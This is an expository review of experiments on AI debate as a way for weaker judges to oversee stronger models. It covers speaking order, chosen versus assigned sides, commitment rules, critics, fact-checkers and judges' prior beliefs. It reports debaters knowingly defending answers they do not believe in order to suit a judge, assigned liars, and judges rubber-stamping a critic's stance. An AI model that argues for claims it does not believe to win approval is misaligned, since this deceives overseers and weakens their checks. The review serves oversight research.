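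The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with about 200 words per turn, and the judge was the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the sequential format, each pair had 290 debates and took turns to open, so the second speaker should win about 145 if order makes no difference. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more than chance would explain. Luck alone would produce at least 162 wins (56%) only about 3% of the time, so the advantage in these pairings was probably more than 6 percentage points. The exception was o3 against Gemini, where o3 won 76% of the debates, so speaking order could change fewer of the verdicts.

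Similarly, GPT-3.5, an older judge, significantly favoured the side that spoke last, according to *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024). Its verdicts also depended on the labels the researchers gave the two sides.

The second speaker's advantage in the 2025 experiment may not come entirely from having the last word, because the two speakers also got their sides in different ways. The first speaker chose its side, and its opponent had to take the other. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of the judge that the researchers had written to clash with the speaker's own beliefs, and it often chose the side that such a judge would like. The real judge had no such personality and had instructions to be objective. The first speaker therefore often defended a view it didn't hold, and the judge may not have held that view either.

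A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. On an average question, the judge chose the same answer in 86% of the sequential debates. Suppose it would have done so whoever spoke last, and that the opener picked the judge's less favoured answer 60% of the time (this second number is invented). The second speaker would then win

0.6 × 86% + 0.4 × 14% = 57%

of the debates without gaining anything from speaking second. Alternating the opener balances the skill of the two models, but it doesn't balance the sides. If both models prefer to defend the same answer, the first speaker defends it in both debates. The experiment shows that this protocol favoured the second speaker, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the order.

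Switching between simultaneous and sequential debate had little effect on which debaters were strongest. Carro and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, which convert into chances of winning, and o3 came first and Claude second in both formats. GPT-4o and Gemini swapped third and fourth place. Based on their ratings, GPT-4o had a 58% chance of beating Gemini in a simultaneous debate and a 49% chance in a sequential one.

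People may lean towards the first speaker instead. In Liu and colleagues' unmanipulated detective debates, 71% of human judges chose the side that spoke first. They chose it about as often when it accused an innocent suspect (68%) as when it accused the culprit (75%). When the researchers rewrote the first speaker's speeches to exploit human biases, that side won 67% of the time, no more than before. Rewriting the second speaker's speeches raised that side's share from 29% to 50%, only enough to draw level with the first speaker.

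The opening speech may have carried unusual weight in this experiment because it introduced the case to judges who had never read the story. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, so differences between stories could also have produced a gap this large. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. To test whether people and models have opposite preferences, researchers would need to run the same debates in both orders with both kinds of judge.

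### When the speakers also vote

In group discussions without a judge, speaking first can be an advantage because later speakers may adopt what they hear. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one strong model in a group with two copies of a weaker one. The three took turns for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. On questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed beforehand and the group settled on one of their two answers, it settled on the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last.

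Accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% when the strong model spoke first to 66.4% when it spoke last. The influence figures cover only about 45% of the questions, so a 21-point shift affects roughly 9% of all questions. On some of those, the weak models had been right or both sides had been wrong.

Conformity seems to explain part of the effect. When Xu and colleagues instructed the strong model to be less agreeable, its influence when speaking last rose by 9.6 points, almost half of what it had lost by not speaking first, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When they also made the weak models more agreeable, the strong model's influence rose further but accuracy fell slightly, presumably because the weak models raised fewer useful objections.

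Some models conform far more than others. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit community where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each discussion ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of disputes when Claude spoke first, but on only 40% when GPT-4.1 did. When they answered simultaneously, they agreed in the first round on 66%, so Claude was, if anything, more likely to disagree after reading GPT-4.1's view.

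The researchers estimated how much each model's verdict depended on what others had already said in the same round. Each earlier speaker who gave a certain verdict multiplied by 9.2 the odds that GPT-4.1 would give the same one. One such speaker would raise a 20% chance of choosing that verdict to about 70%. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.03 for Claude, which is practically no effect.

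Once GPT-4.1 had given a verdict, however, it rarely changed it. In simultaneous discussions, it revised its first verdict in 3.1% of disputes with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. Claude revised its first verdict in 28% of its disputes with GPT-4.1, and Gemini did so in 41%. The same model could therefore appear resistant to change or compliant, depending on whether the rules made it give a verdict before it saw another model's.

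The first speaker's influence can also fade. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent discussed political topics in all six speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three agents leaned further right in the early rounds if the Republican spoke first, and further left if the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

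These findings are weak evidence about debates with a judge, where speakers usually have fixed sides. Carro and colleagues didn't let their debaters concede, so Alice couldn't win by persuading Bob. An early speech can still influence the judge, but so can a late one that nobody answers.

Speaking order also differs from the order in which a model reads finished arguments. Xu and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which researchers rearranged viewpoints that agents had written independently and found that those placed later had more influence. A view can therefore gain influence when it is spoken early, because others adopt it, and also when it appears late in the text a model reads.

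### Assigned and chosen sides

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers so that none would have to lie, but a debater that is free to choose may still pick an answer it doesn't believe. To find out what their four models believed, Carro and colleagues asked each one 300 questions several times in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They then told a model that its goal was to convince a judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The model rarely abandoned its own view when they said nothing about the judge, but often did when they described a judge with opposing views. For instance, a model that put doing one's duty above retribution had to choose which side to defend before a judge described as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

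Claude and Gemini were more likely to switch sides in consultancy, where they would have no opponent, while the two OpenAI models were more likely to switch in debate. Letting debaters choose their side therefore means they don't have to argue for an answer they believe is false, but they still have an incentive to choose the one the judge favors. Hiding the judge's opinions might reduce that incentive, although a model trained on thousands of verdicts could probably infer them.

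All four models were more persuasive when they defended positions they believed, so switching sides was not necessarily a good strategy. In consultancy, this advantage held whether the model chose its position or the researchers assigned it.

Carro and colleagues found evidence against the natural explanation, that models make better arguments for things they believe. They gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the position the model believed and one against it, without telling it which was which. GPT-5-chat more often judged the argument against the model's belief to be clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

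These arguments won fewer debates than they would have if the better argument always won. One possible reason is that the judge already shared the debaters' opinions. In the simultaneous debates, an average of about 85% of the judge's verdicts on a question favoured the same answer, even though the debaters and their sides varied. Language models learn from similar material and may share many moral opinions. A model would then win more often when it defended a position it believed, even with worse arguments, because the judge believed it too. The researchers suspect that the judge's beliefs played a substantial role, but they didn't measure those beliefs. We could test whether the debater's belief or the judge's belief explains the wins by using questions on which the two disagree.

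Shared opinions could also explain the quality ratings. It takes only a few words to argue that a student shouldn't cheat in an exam, but defending cheating requires some ingenuity. Carro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that lying takes people more effort than telling the truth and can lead them to tell more elaborate stories. They are unsure whether this applies to language models.

The ratings and the verdicts also measure different things. GPT-5-chat rated single arguments for qualities such as clarity, while the debate judge read whole debates and decided which answer was right. A clear, relevant argument with plenty of evidence can still fail to support its conclusion. The results are good evidence against the view that the better-presented case wins, but they don't show whether the sounder case wins, because nobody rated the soundness of the reasoning. When a question has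 a correct answer, the judge should reject a wrong one even if its advocate writes better.

Carro and colleagues define lying as defending something the debater doesn't believe, and they read their results as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This reading seems too strong. If the judge's opinions explain the advantage, the experiment shows only that it is hard to talk a judge out of a view, and that would also be true of a false view.

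### Declaring an answer in advance

In most text debates, the debaters declare their answers before they argue, so there is little evidence about what happens when they don't. The best comparison comes from the 2018 experiment with hidden digits, in which Irving and colleagues had one player argue for the true digit and the other lie. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and the judge chose between the two named digits. In the other, the liar named nothing and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

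With six random pixels and no players, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. The honest player won 74.4% of debates when the liar didn't have to declare a digit and 88.9% when it did. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2%, 59.7% and 85.2%. Requiring the declaration therefore accounted for about half the total improvement over random pixels with six pixels and more than two-thirds with four.

To see why, suppose the digit is a 5. If the liar has to commit to "8" in advance, the honest player can look for pixels that fit a 5 but not an 8, without worrying that the judge will see a 6. If the liar hasn't committed, those same pixels might rule out an 8 but leave a 6 plausible, and the liar can then reveal pixels that favour the 6. So the honest player has to guard against all nine wrong digits with only three pixels of its own.

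The judge did better because the honest player could choose different pixels for each lie. Having two options instead of ten did not by itself help the judge, since the researchers played a separate debate for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. If the revealed pixels had been the same in every debate, the two versions would have given the same result.

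Declaring an answer also removed most of the advantage of moving last. The table shows how often the honest player won:

| | Liar moves last | Honest player moves last |
|---|---|---|
| **Four pixels, no declaration** | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| **Four pixels, lie declared** | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| **Six pixels, no declaration** | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| **Six pixels, lie declared** | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Moving last gained the honest player 14 to 17 points without a declaration, and about 3 with one. The liar benefits most from the last move if it can still change its story to fit what the judge has seen. Speaking order and prior commitment interact, so a figure for the effect of speaking order means little unless we also know what the debaters have committed to.

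A rule about evidence affected which lies succeeded. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, not the black background, so the honest player could not prove that a digit wasn't an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a line. The most successful lies passed off other digits as 8s or 9s.

These numbers come from players that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and could not misreport a pixel. Debaters that use language can invent evidence or reinterpret what they said earlier, so a declared answer may constrain them less.

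### When both debaters can give the same answer

The 2018 experiment always had an assigned liar, so the two players could never name the same digit. A 2026 follow-up drops this restriction. Its authors argue that a realistic protocol should let debaters agree, because it is hard to decide whether two answers to an open-ended question are really different. They divided each image into 36 cells and let the debaters reveal four. The proposer always named an answer first, and the researchers compared three rules for the critic:

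- The critic names no answer and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's.
- The critic names an answer before the debaters reveal any cells.
- The critic names an answer after they have revealed all four.

The second rule has an unexpected flaw, because the critic can avoid losing by repeating the proposer's answer. The proposer's reward is the score of its own answer minus the score of the critic's, and the critic's reward is the negative of that. Suppose the proposer says "5", and the judge would give 5 a score of 0.8 and the best rival 0.3. The critic would lose 0.5 by naming the rival. If it also says "5", both rewards are 0 whichever cells the debaters reveal, so neither has a reason to show the judge anything useful.

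Under the third rule, the critic can still agree with the proposer, but only after the evidence has been revealed. Until then, the critic has a reason to reveal cells that make another answer look better, and the proposer has a reason to defend its own answer.

The researchers trained a separate judge for each rule, so that it could learn how the debaters chose their evidence. The table shows the judges' accuracy on handwritten digits when each debater revealed two cells, compared with a single advocate who revealed all four:

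| | Judge doesn't see the named answers | Judge sees them |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic names no answer** | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| **Critic names one before the evidence** | 58.4% | 94.0% |
| **Critic names one after the evidence** | 87.8% | 94.1% |
| **No critic** | 95.8% | 94.4% |

When the judge couldn't see the answers, making the critic commit early reduced the judge's accuracy to about the level expected from random cells (60.6%). The proposer still named the correct digit 93.8% of the time under this rule, but the judge had to infer the digit from cells that neither debater had chosen carefully. Having the critic commit at the end instead raised the judge's accuracy by 29 points.

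When the judge could see the answers, timing made no difference. The judge learned mostly to trust the proposer, while false answers remained risky because the cells might expose them. A single advocate then did as well as any debate, so the results with trained judges give little reason to add a critic.

The critic did help when the researchers trained the judge on random cells and then left it unchanged. With this judge, which was easier to fool, the strongest proposer named the correct answer 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often when there was a critic, depending on the set of images. But debate was never more than 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's guesses over all possible sets of four cells. The researchers conclude that the critic mainly stopped the proposer from finding the rare cells that fool the judge. They note that random evidence is unusually helpful in images,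 since a few random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it.

The two image experiments' findings on commitment are compatible. An early declaration helped in 2018 because it committed the player who had to lie to a single answer, but it did harm in the follow-up because it let the critic agree with the proposer and make the evidence irrelevant. Late commitment avoids this problem, but it again lets a dishonest critic wait to see which false answer fits the evidence. The researchers suggest trying late commitment in debates between language models. The proposer would probably need another turn there to respond to a rival answer that the critic names only at the end.

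## The number of turns and the judge's access to evidence

A second turn lets one debater answer the other's objection, but it may also give the judge new evidence. If longer debates produce better verdicts, either could be the reason. We can separate the two by measuring how well judges do with the evidence alone, and then how much the arguments and replies add.

### Early experiments with short stories

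Several early experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid freelance writers to read a story and argue for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. The judges had 90 seconds with the story, far too little to read it. Some judges had only the story, some also had the quotations, and some had the story, the quotations and the arguments.

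The quotations made judges more accurate, but the arguments didn't. Judges did best when they had the quotations without the arguments. The researchers suspected this was because the writers had worked independently, so neither argument pointed out the other's flaws.

Later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per verdict. Judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals, and they could abstain. They were right 72.8% of the time after the openings and 72.2% after the rebuttals. With quotations but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. None of these differences was statistically significant, and arguments still didn't help when judges had a stronger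 incentive to abstain if unsure.

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection in 2023 and did find a benefit, the 10-point advantage over consultancy mentioned earlier. Their judges never saw the story, and in 91% of the debates they started between 45% and 55% sure of each answer. The judges could ask questions and choose when to end the debate, which they did after 2.7 rounds on average.

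Judges in debates did better than judges in consultancies even though they saw less of the story. Debaters revealed 3.5% of it on average, while consultants revealed 5.8%. But in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In a debate, the opponent would have had a strong incentive to quote it.

A year later, Kenton and colleagues directly compared debates where the evidence was hidden from the judge with debates where the judge could see it. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models served as judges. In three of the nine tasks, only the debaters could read the article that the questions were about. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

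When the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than alone. On text questions where the judge could see everything, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and gave Gemini 1.0 Pro no clear gain. Gemma 7B did better alone on these questions, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

### Why the results disagreed

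The four experiments differed in several rules at once:

| | Parrish, one turn | Parrish, two turns | Michael | Kenton (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge's access to the source** | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only, or everything |
| **Turns per side** | 1 | 2 | Judge decides | 3 |
| **Debaters** | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
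| **Main comparison** | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | One expert, wrong half the time | One expert, wrong half the time, and the judge alone |
| **Did debate help?** | No | No | Yes | Yes against the expert, mixed against the judge alone |

The debaters' skill mattered in Michael and colleagues' experiment, though it may not fully explain the results. Most of the human debaters came from a university debate team. When GPT-4 debated under the same rules, judges were right 78% of the time, no better than the 80% they achieved with a GPT-4 consultant. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition.

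But argument quality can't be the whole explanation. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of their arguments and rebuttals from 1 to 10, and the average was above 7. In the 2024 experiment, the same model played the debaters throughout, yet debate's advantage over the judge alone was much clearer when the judge couldn't see the article.

The experiments also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the relevant quotations and some access to the story. Michael and colleagues tested whether a second expert helps a judge who would otherwise hear only one, a consultant who is wrong half the time. Suppose judges would score 75% with quotations alone, 75% with a debate and 65% with a consultant. The first comparison would show no benefit from debate, and the second would show a benefit of 10 percentage points.

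Neither Michael and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues tested a judge who saw the debaters' quotations without their arguments. Some of the benefit they found from debate when the text was hidden from the judge may therefore come from the debaters finding the right passages, rather than from their arguing about what the passages mean.

Debate is also a poor substitute for the source if the judge can read it. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that every judge did best when given the article. Debate could still be useful for material too long for the judge to read. But this result means we can learn little from success with hidden articles about whether debate helps a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

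### One critique with everything in view

Elasky and colleagues tested that harder case in May 2026 with 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The judge saw the problem and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. In each of five pairs of models, the debater could solve more of the problems than the judge. The largest gap was on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

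In the full debate, the proposer gave an answer, the critic gave an opening stance, and the two then made simultaneous speeches in two rounds. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 in three of the formats described earlier, and how far the critic's own macro-F1, calculated from the published counts, exceeded that of a judge who saw only the answer. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

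| Debater / judge | Consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals | Critic's lead | Judge checks (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code** | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.846 | +0.19 | 99% → 98% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles** | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.896 | +0.18 | 88% → 91% |
| **Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles** | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.761 | +0.12 | 100% → 100% |
| **gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code** | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.773 | −0.06 | 82% → 31% |
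| **Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code** | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.752 | +0.01 | 67% → 53% |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points with the first three pairs and made no clear difference with the other two. The large Qwen pair gained only 7 points under the simpler judge instructions discussed earlier, so the gains across the first three pairs range from about 7 to 16 points. The experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 points with gpt-oss and 5 with the small Qwen pair.

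Most of the benefit came from catching wrong answers. With the three successful pairs, the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share in which it rejected a right one hardly changed.

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

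The critic has little to add if the judge can already assess an answer as well as the critic. The critic's advantage over the judge is different from the gap between solving a problem and checking a solution. Every debater in the experiment was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two for which debate failed.

Two of the programming debates show what checking involves. One problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. For three nodes, the smallest total is 5, but the proposer's code also accepted 3 and 4. A judge who saw only the code checked it against the examples in the problem statement and accepted it. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked out the minimum independently, built a new test case and found the error.

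In the other debate, the proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic raised this case. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table in which the program handled 0 separately and printed 1. The program had no such step, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers also had the larger Qwen model, instead of the smaller one, judge the same transcripts. Its macro-F1 was 0.805 for consultancy and 0.837 for debate, so the benefit of debate fell from 14 points to about 3. This fits the first condition, because a critic is less useful to a judge of equal ability.

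Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In every pair, either both conditions were met or neither was, so we can't tell whether one alone would be enough. Both failures were on code and involved less capable models, which might explain them just as well. Claude Opus labeled whether each judge had checked the answer, and no person verified the labels.

A month later, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems. The gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on code, gained 6 points over consultancy on these problems, so whether debate helps depends on the task as well as the models. But the pair's judge did about as well when it saw only the answer (0.750) as with a full debate (0.746). The proposer's defence had made the judge worse, and the critic only offset that loss.

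The size of the benefit also depends on the measure. Julian Michael, a co-author of the 2023 story experiment, objected that F1 scores can favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges agree with the proposer more often. Elasky and colleagues calculated that, for the large Qwen pair on code, random judges with the same rates of agreement would produce an F1 gap of about 1 point. The observed gap was 14 points. Debate raised accuracy by about 8 points with that pair and 11 with each of the two pairs on puzzles.

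### What the replies add

With the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94–99% of the time. Leaving the rebuttals out cut the cost of judging a debate with the Opus pair from $1.55 to $0.76.

Other experiments also found little benefit from extra turns, and one found that they did harm. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three turns to one and saw no significant change in accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models. In *MADRAG* (2026), a judge scored essays after an advocate and a sceptic had argued about them, and adding a second round made the scores agree much less with the reference scores.

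In theory, replies should help by narrowing the dispute to a point that the judge can settle. But in some of the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues published, the critic repeated a mistake after being corrected, which gave the judge more to read without narrowing the dispute. In one puzzle debate, the critic worked out the right rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, and made the same mistake after the proposer quoted the row again. In a programming debate, the critic left out a step when it traced the code, and restated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed this out.

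The first critique may also have contained everything that mattered. A program is wrong if it fails on one input, so a critic who finds that input can show the program is wrong in a single message. One critique would be less likely to be enough in a dispute about an experiment's design, where each objection might have a reasonable answer.

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment sometimes stopped too soon. Of about 24 debates with wrong verdicts, six ended after a single round, and in two the judge stopped immediately after switching sides. In both situations, the debaters had no chance to answer the reasoning behind the verdict. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in such cases. That might help, but we can't tell from their count without also knowing how often judges who stopped early were right.

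A longer exchange helps only if the judge can follow it. Compared with debate, the cooperative method of Jiang and colleagues improved results for the weakest judge by 6.3% on average, but reduced them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges. Strong judges may learn from opposing arguments that confuse weak ones.

These results don't show whether rebuttals are worth having in training. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that an extra turn during training helped most when the judge was weaker. Group discussions without a judge show a similar pattern to judged debates. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), accuracy fluctuated or levelled off as models discussed a question for more rounds. Adding participants helped more, raising accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 53.4% with two models to 56.6% with six.

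### The critic or the critique?

Adding a critic is a change to the rules, but it seems to have produced the gains in the May experiment almost entirely through the arguments the critic made. The same change did nothing for two of the five pairs. Adding a second consultant, which also meant another speaker and more text, didn't produce the benefit either.

The critique has two parts, a stance ("agree" or "disagree") and the reasons for it. The reasons may persuade the judge, or the judge may just copy the stance. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within about 3 points of the critic's, as we would expect if the judge copied the stance.

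Elasky and colleagues examined this more closely in June and found that the large Qwen judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They concluded that the judge was probably "rubber stamping" much of the time, despite its instructions to verify the solution. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier finding that the same judge did its own checking in 98% of correct verdicts in debates, though a judge might check superficially and still accept the critic's conclusion. The questions that the critic gets wrong are also likely to be harder, so recall would probably be lower on them even if the judge worked independently.

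Copying can work well here because another rule lets the critic agree. About 26% of the large Qwen proposer's answers were wrong, but among the answers the critic disagreed with, about 85% were wrong, so the critic's stance alone was strong evidence. If the rules had forced the critic to object to every answer, the judge would have learned nothing from the fact that it objected, and only its reasons could have helped.

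To find out which part of the critique matters, researchers could show some judges only the critic's stance and others the full critique. They could also give judges well-written critiques that reach the wrong conclusion, which a judge who weighs reasons should resist more often than one who copies the critic. This matters for oversight because a judge who copies the critic is only as reliable as the critic. Michael thought that because the critic was free to agree, the method was a more elaborate grader rather than an adversarial debate, and that the adversarial version was the one worth testing.

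### When checking makes the judge worse

A 2026 experiment found that letting weak judges check a few of the debaters' claims can do more harm than letting them check none. Such checks are an obvious remedy if weak judges rely too much on what debaters tell them.

The researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, along with 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds, one defending the correct answer and the other a false one. The judge couldn't read the description, but it could ask another copy of the model, acting as a fact-checker, whether the text supported an assertion. The fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

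The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **70B judge** | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| **8B judge** | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The figure for 20 checks comes from 39 debates, and each of the others comes from 318. The smaller judge's increase with one check could easily be chance, but the larger judge's error rate rose more than fourfold. Because the judges read the same transcripts however many checks they had, this is a direct effect of the rule.

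The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without fact-checks but wrongly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the fact-checker had answered "no". For instance, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but didn't say whether there was a dispute. The fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

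The smaller judge made a different mistake in about 80% of its cases. It asked the fact-checker about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The fact-checker confirmed the statement, and the judge took the confirmation as a reason to believe that debater's conclusion.

A judge who gave each reply its proper weight would not do worse on average for having it. Suppose the transcript makes the judge 98% sure that Alice is right, which is odds of 49 to 1. The judge checks a claim that is true only if Alice is right, and the fact-checker says "no". If it says "no" to 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones, the odds fall to

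49 × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 5.4 to 1

The judge should still be about 84% confident in Alice. To rule against her, it would have to give one unreliable reply more weight than the rest of the debate.

Judges can make the same mistake when they check for themselves. In one of the programming debates examined by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge overruled them because of a supposed bug that the previous line of code prevented. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no significant difference or made them less accurate. They suspected that weak judges were replacing the debaters' better reasoning with their own.

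The harm may also depend on who chooses the claim to check. In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent chooses it and has a strong incentive to pick one that is both false and important. In the fictional-worlds experiment, the weak judge chose, and the smaller judge often picked a claim that didn't matter. Letting each debater nominate one of the other's claims for checking might avoid this problem, but it wouldn't help if the fact-checker gave the wrong answer.

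## The judge's own beliefs and errors

The judges in the fictional-worlds experiment couldn't have had an opinion about the questions beforehand, because the worlds didn't exist. Judges of real questions usually have one, and if they hold it firmly enough, neither the rules nor the arguments will change the verdict.

### An experiment with 507 people

Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments to measure how far a debate can move such judges. They chose ten discoveries and technologies that few people know much about, and wrote one true and one false general statement about each. For example, the false statement about supersonic aircraft was that nobody has built a reliable one. They then wrote ten pairs of specific statements per topic. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false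 one was that it paid for research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two specific statements. The judges were 507 people, who each took part in only one of five versions of the experiment, and eight language models, which gave more than 75,000 verdicts. This table shows how often some of them were right before and after:

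| Judge and format | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People, debate** | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| **People, debate, then a related question** | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| **People, consultancy** | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| **GPT-5.2, debate** | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, debate** | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate** | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| **GPT-4o, debate** | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
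| **Claude Sonnet 4, debate** | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy** | 84.4% | 76.6% | .041 |

The p-values allow for the number of tests, and by convention a result is significant if p is below .05.

Of the 92 people in the first row, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 of 80 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

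The final accuracies of the debate and consultancy groups differ by 9 points, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The case for debate is stronger if we compare how much each group's accuracy changed, because the consultancy group happened to start 10 points higher.

People who began with the mistaken general belief gained more from debate than those with the correct one. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, while the other group's rose from 62% to 70%. Neither gain is significant on its own, and people who start at 20% have more room to improve.

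To test whether a debate changes more than one answer, the 89 people in the second row of the table read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, since this group was about as accurate as the people who answered the question they had read about. But the group's 58.4% accuracy is not significantly better than chance. The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups is also wide enough that most of the 16-point gain could have been lost.

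### Model judges that began wrong

The models had much less to learn than the people did. Carro and colleagues think the facts were probably in the models' training data. They also think debate helps most when it gives the judge information and least when it has to overturn a belief. Claude Sonnet 4 may also be too close in ability to the debaters to gain much from them. Its fall after debate was not quite statistically significant, and it fell about as far after consultancy.

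To study models that began with a mistake, the researchers assigned general beliefs to the other models as they had to Claude Sonnet 4. Debate then had these effects on accuracy:

| Judge | Correct belief | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| **GPT-4o** | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

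Debate helped GPT-5.2 when it started with the correct belief and harmed it when it started with the mistaken one. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted in the same directions, but the shifts were small enough to be due to chance. Debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro regardless of which belief they started with.

A firm belief can't explain the GPT-5.2 result by itself. Suppose two judges both think the arguments in a debate favour the true answer by 3 to 1. If the first judge was 90% sure of that answer beforehand, the odds go from 9:1 to 27:1, or 96%. If the second was only 10% sure, they go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. Both judges move towards the truth. The second judge would move away from it only if the belief changed how the judge read the arguments, which is an interaction between the prior belief B and the transcript T.

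Such an interaction can be reasonable. Someone who is certain that no supersonic airliner ever flew might take a debater's account of Concorde as a sign that the debater makes things up. But it may also be that reading the debate simply helped GPT-5.2 answer more consistently from its assigned point of view. The models were instructed to answer from that point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The debaters had to argue in line with the general statement behind their side, so the debate made it obvious which answer fitted the assigned belief.

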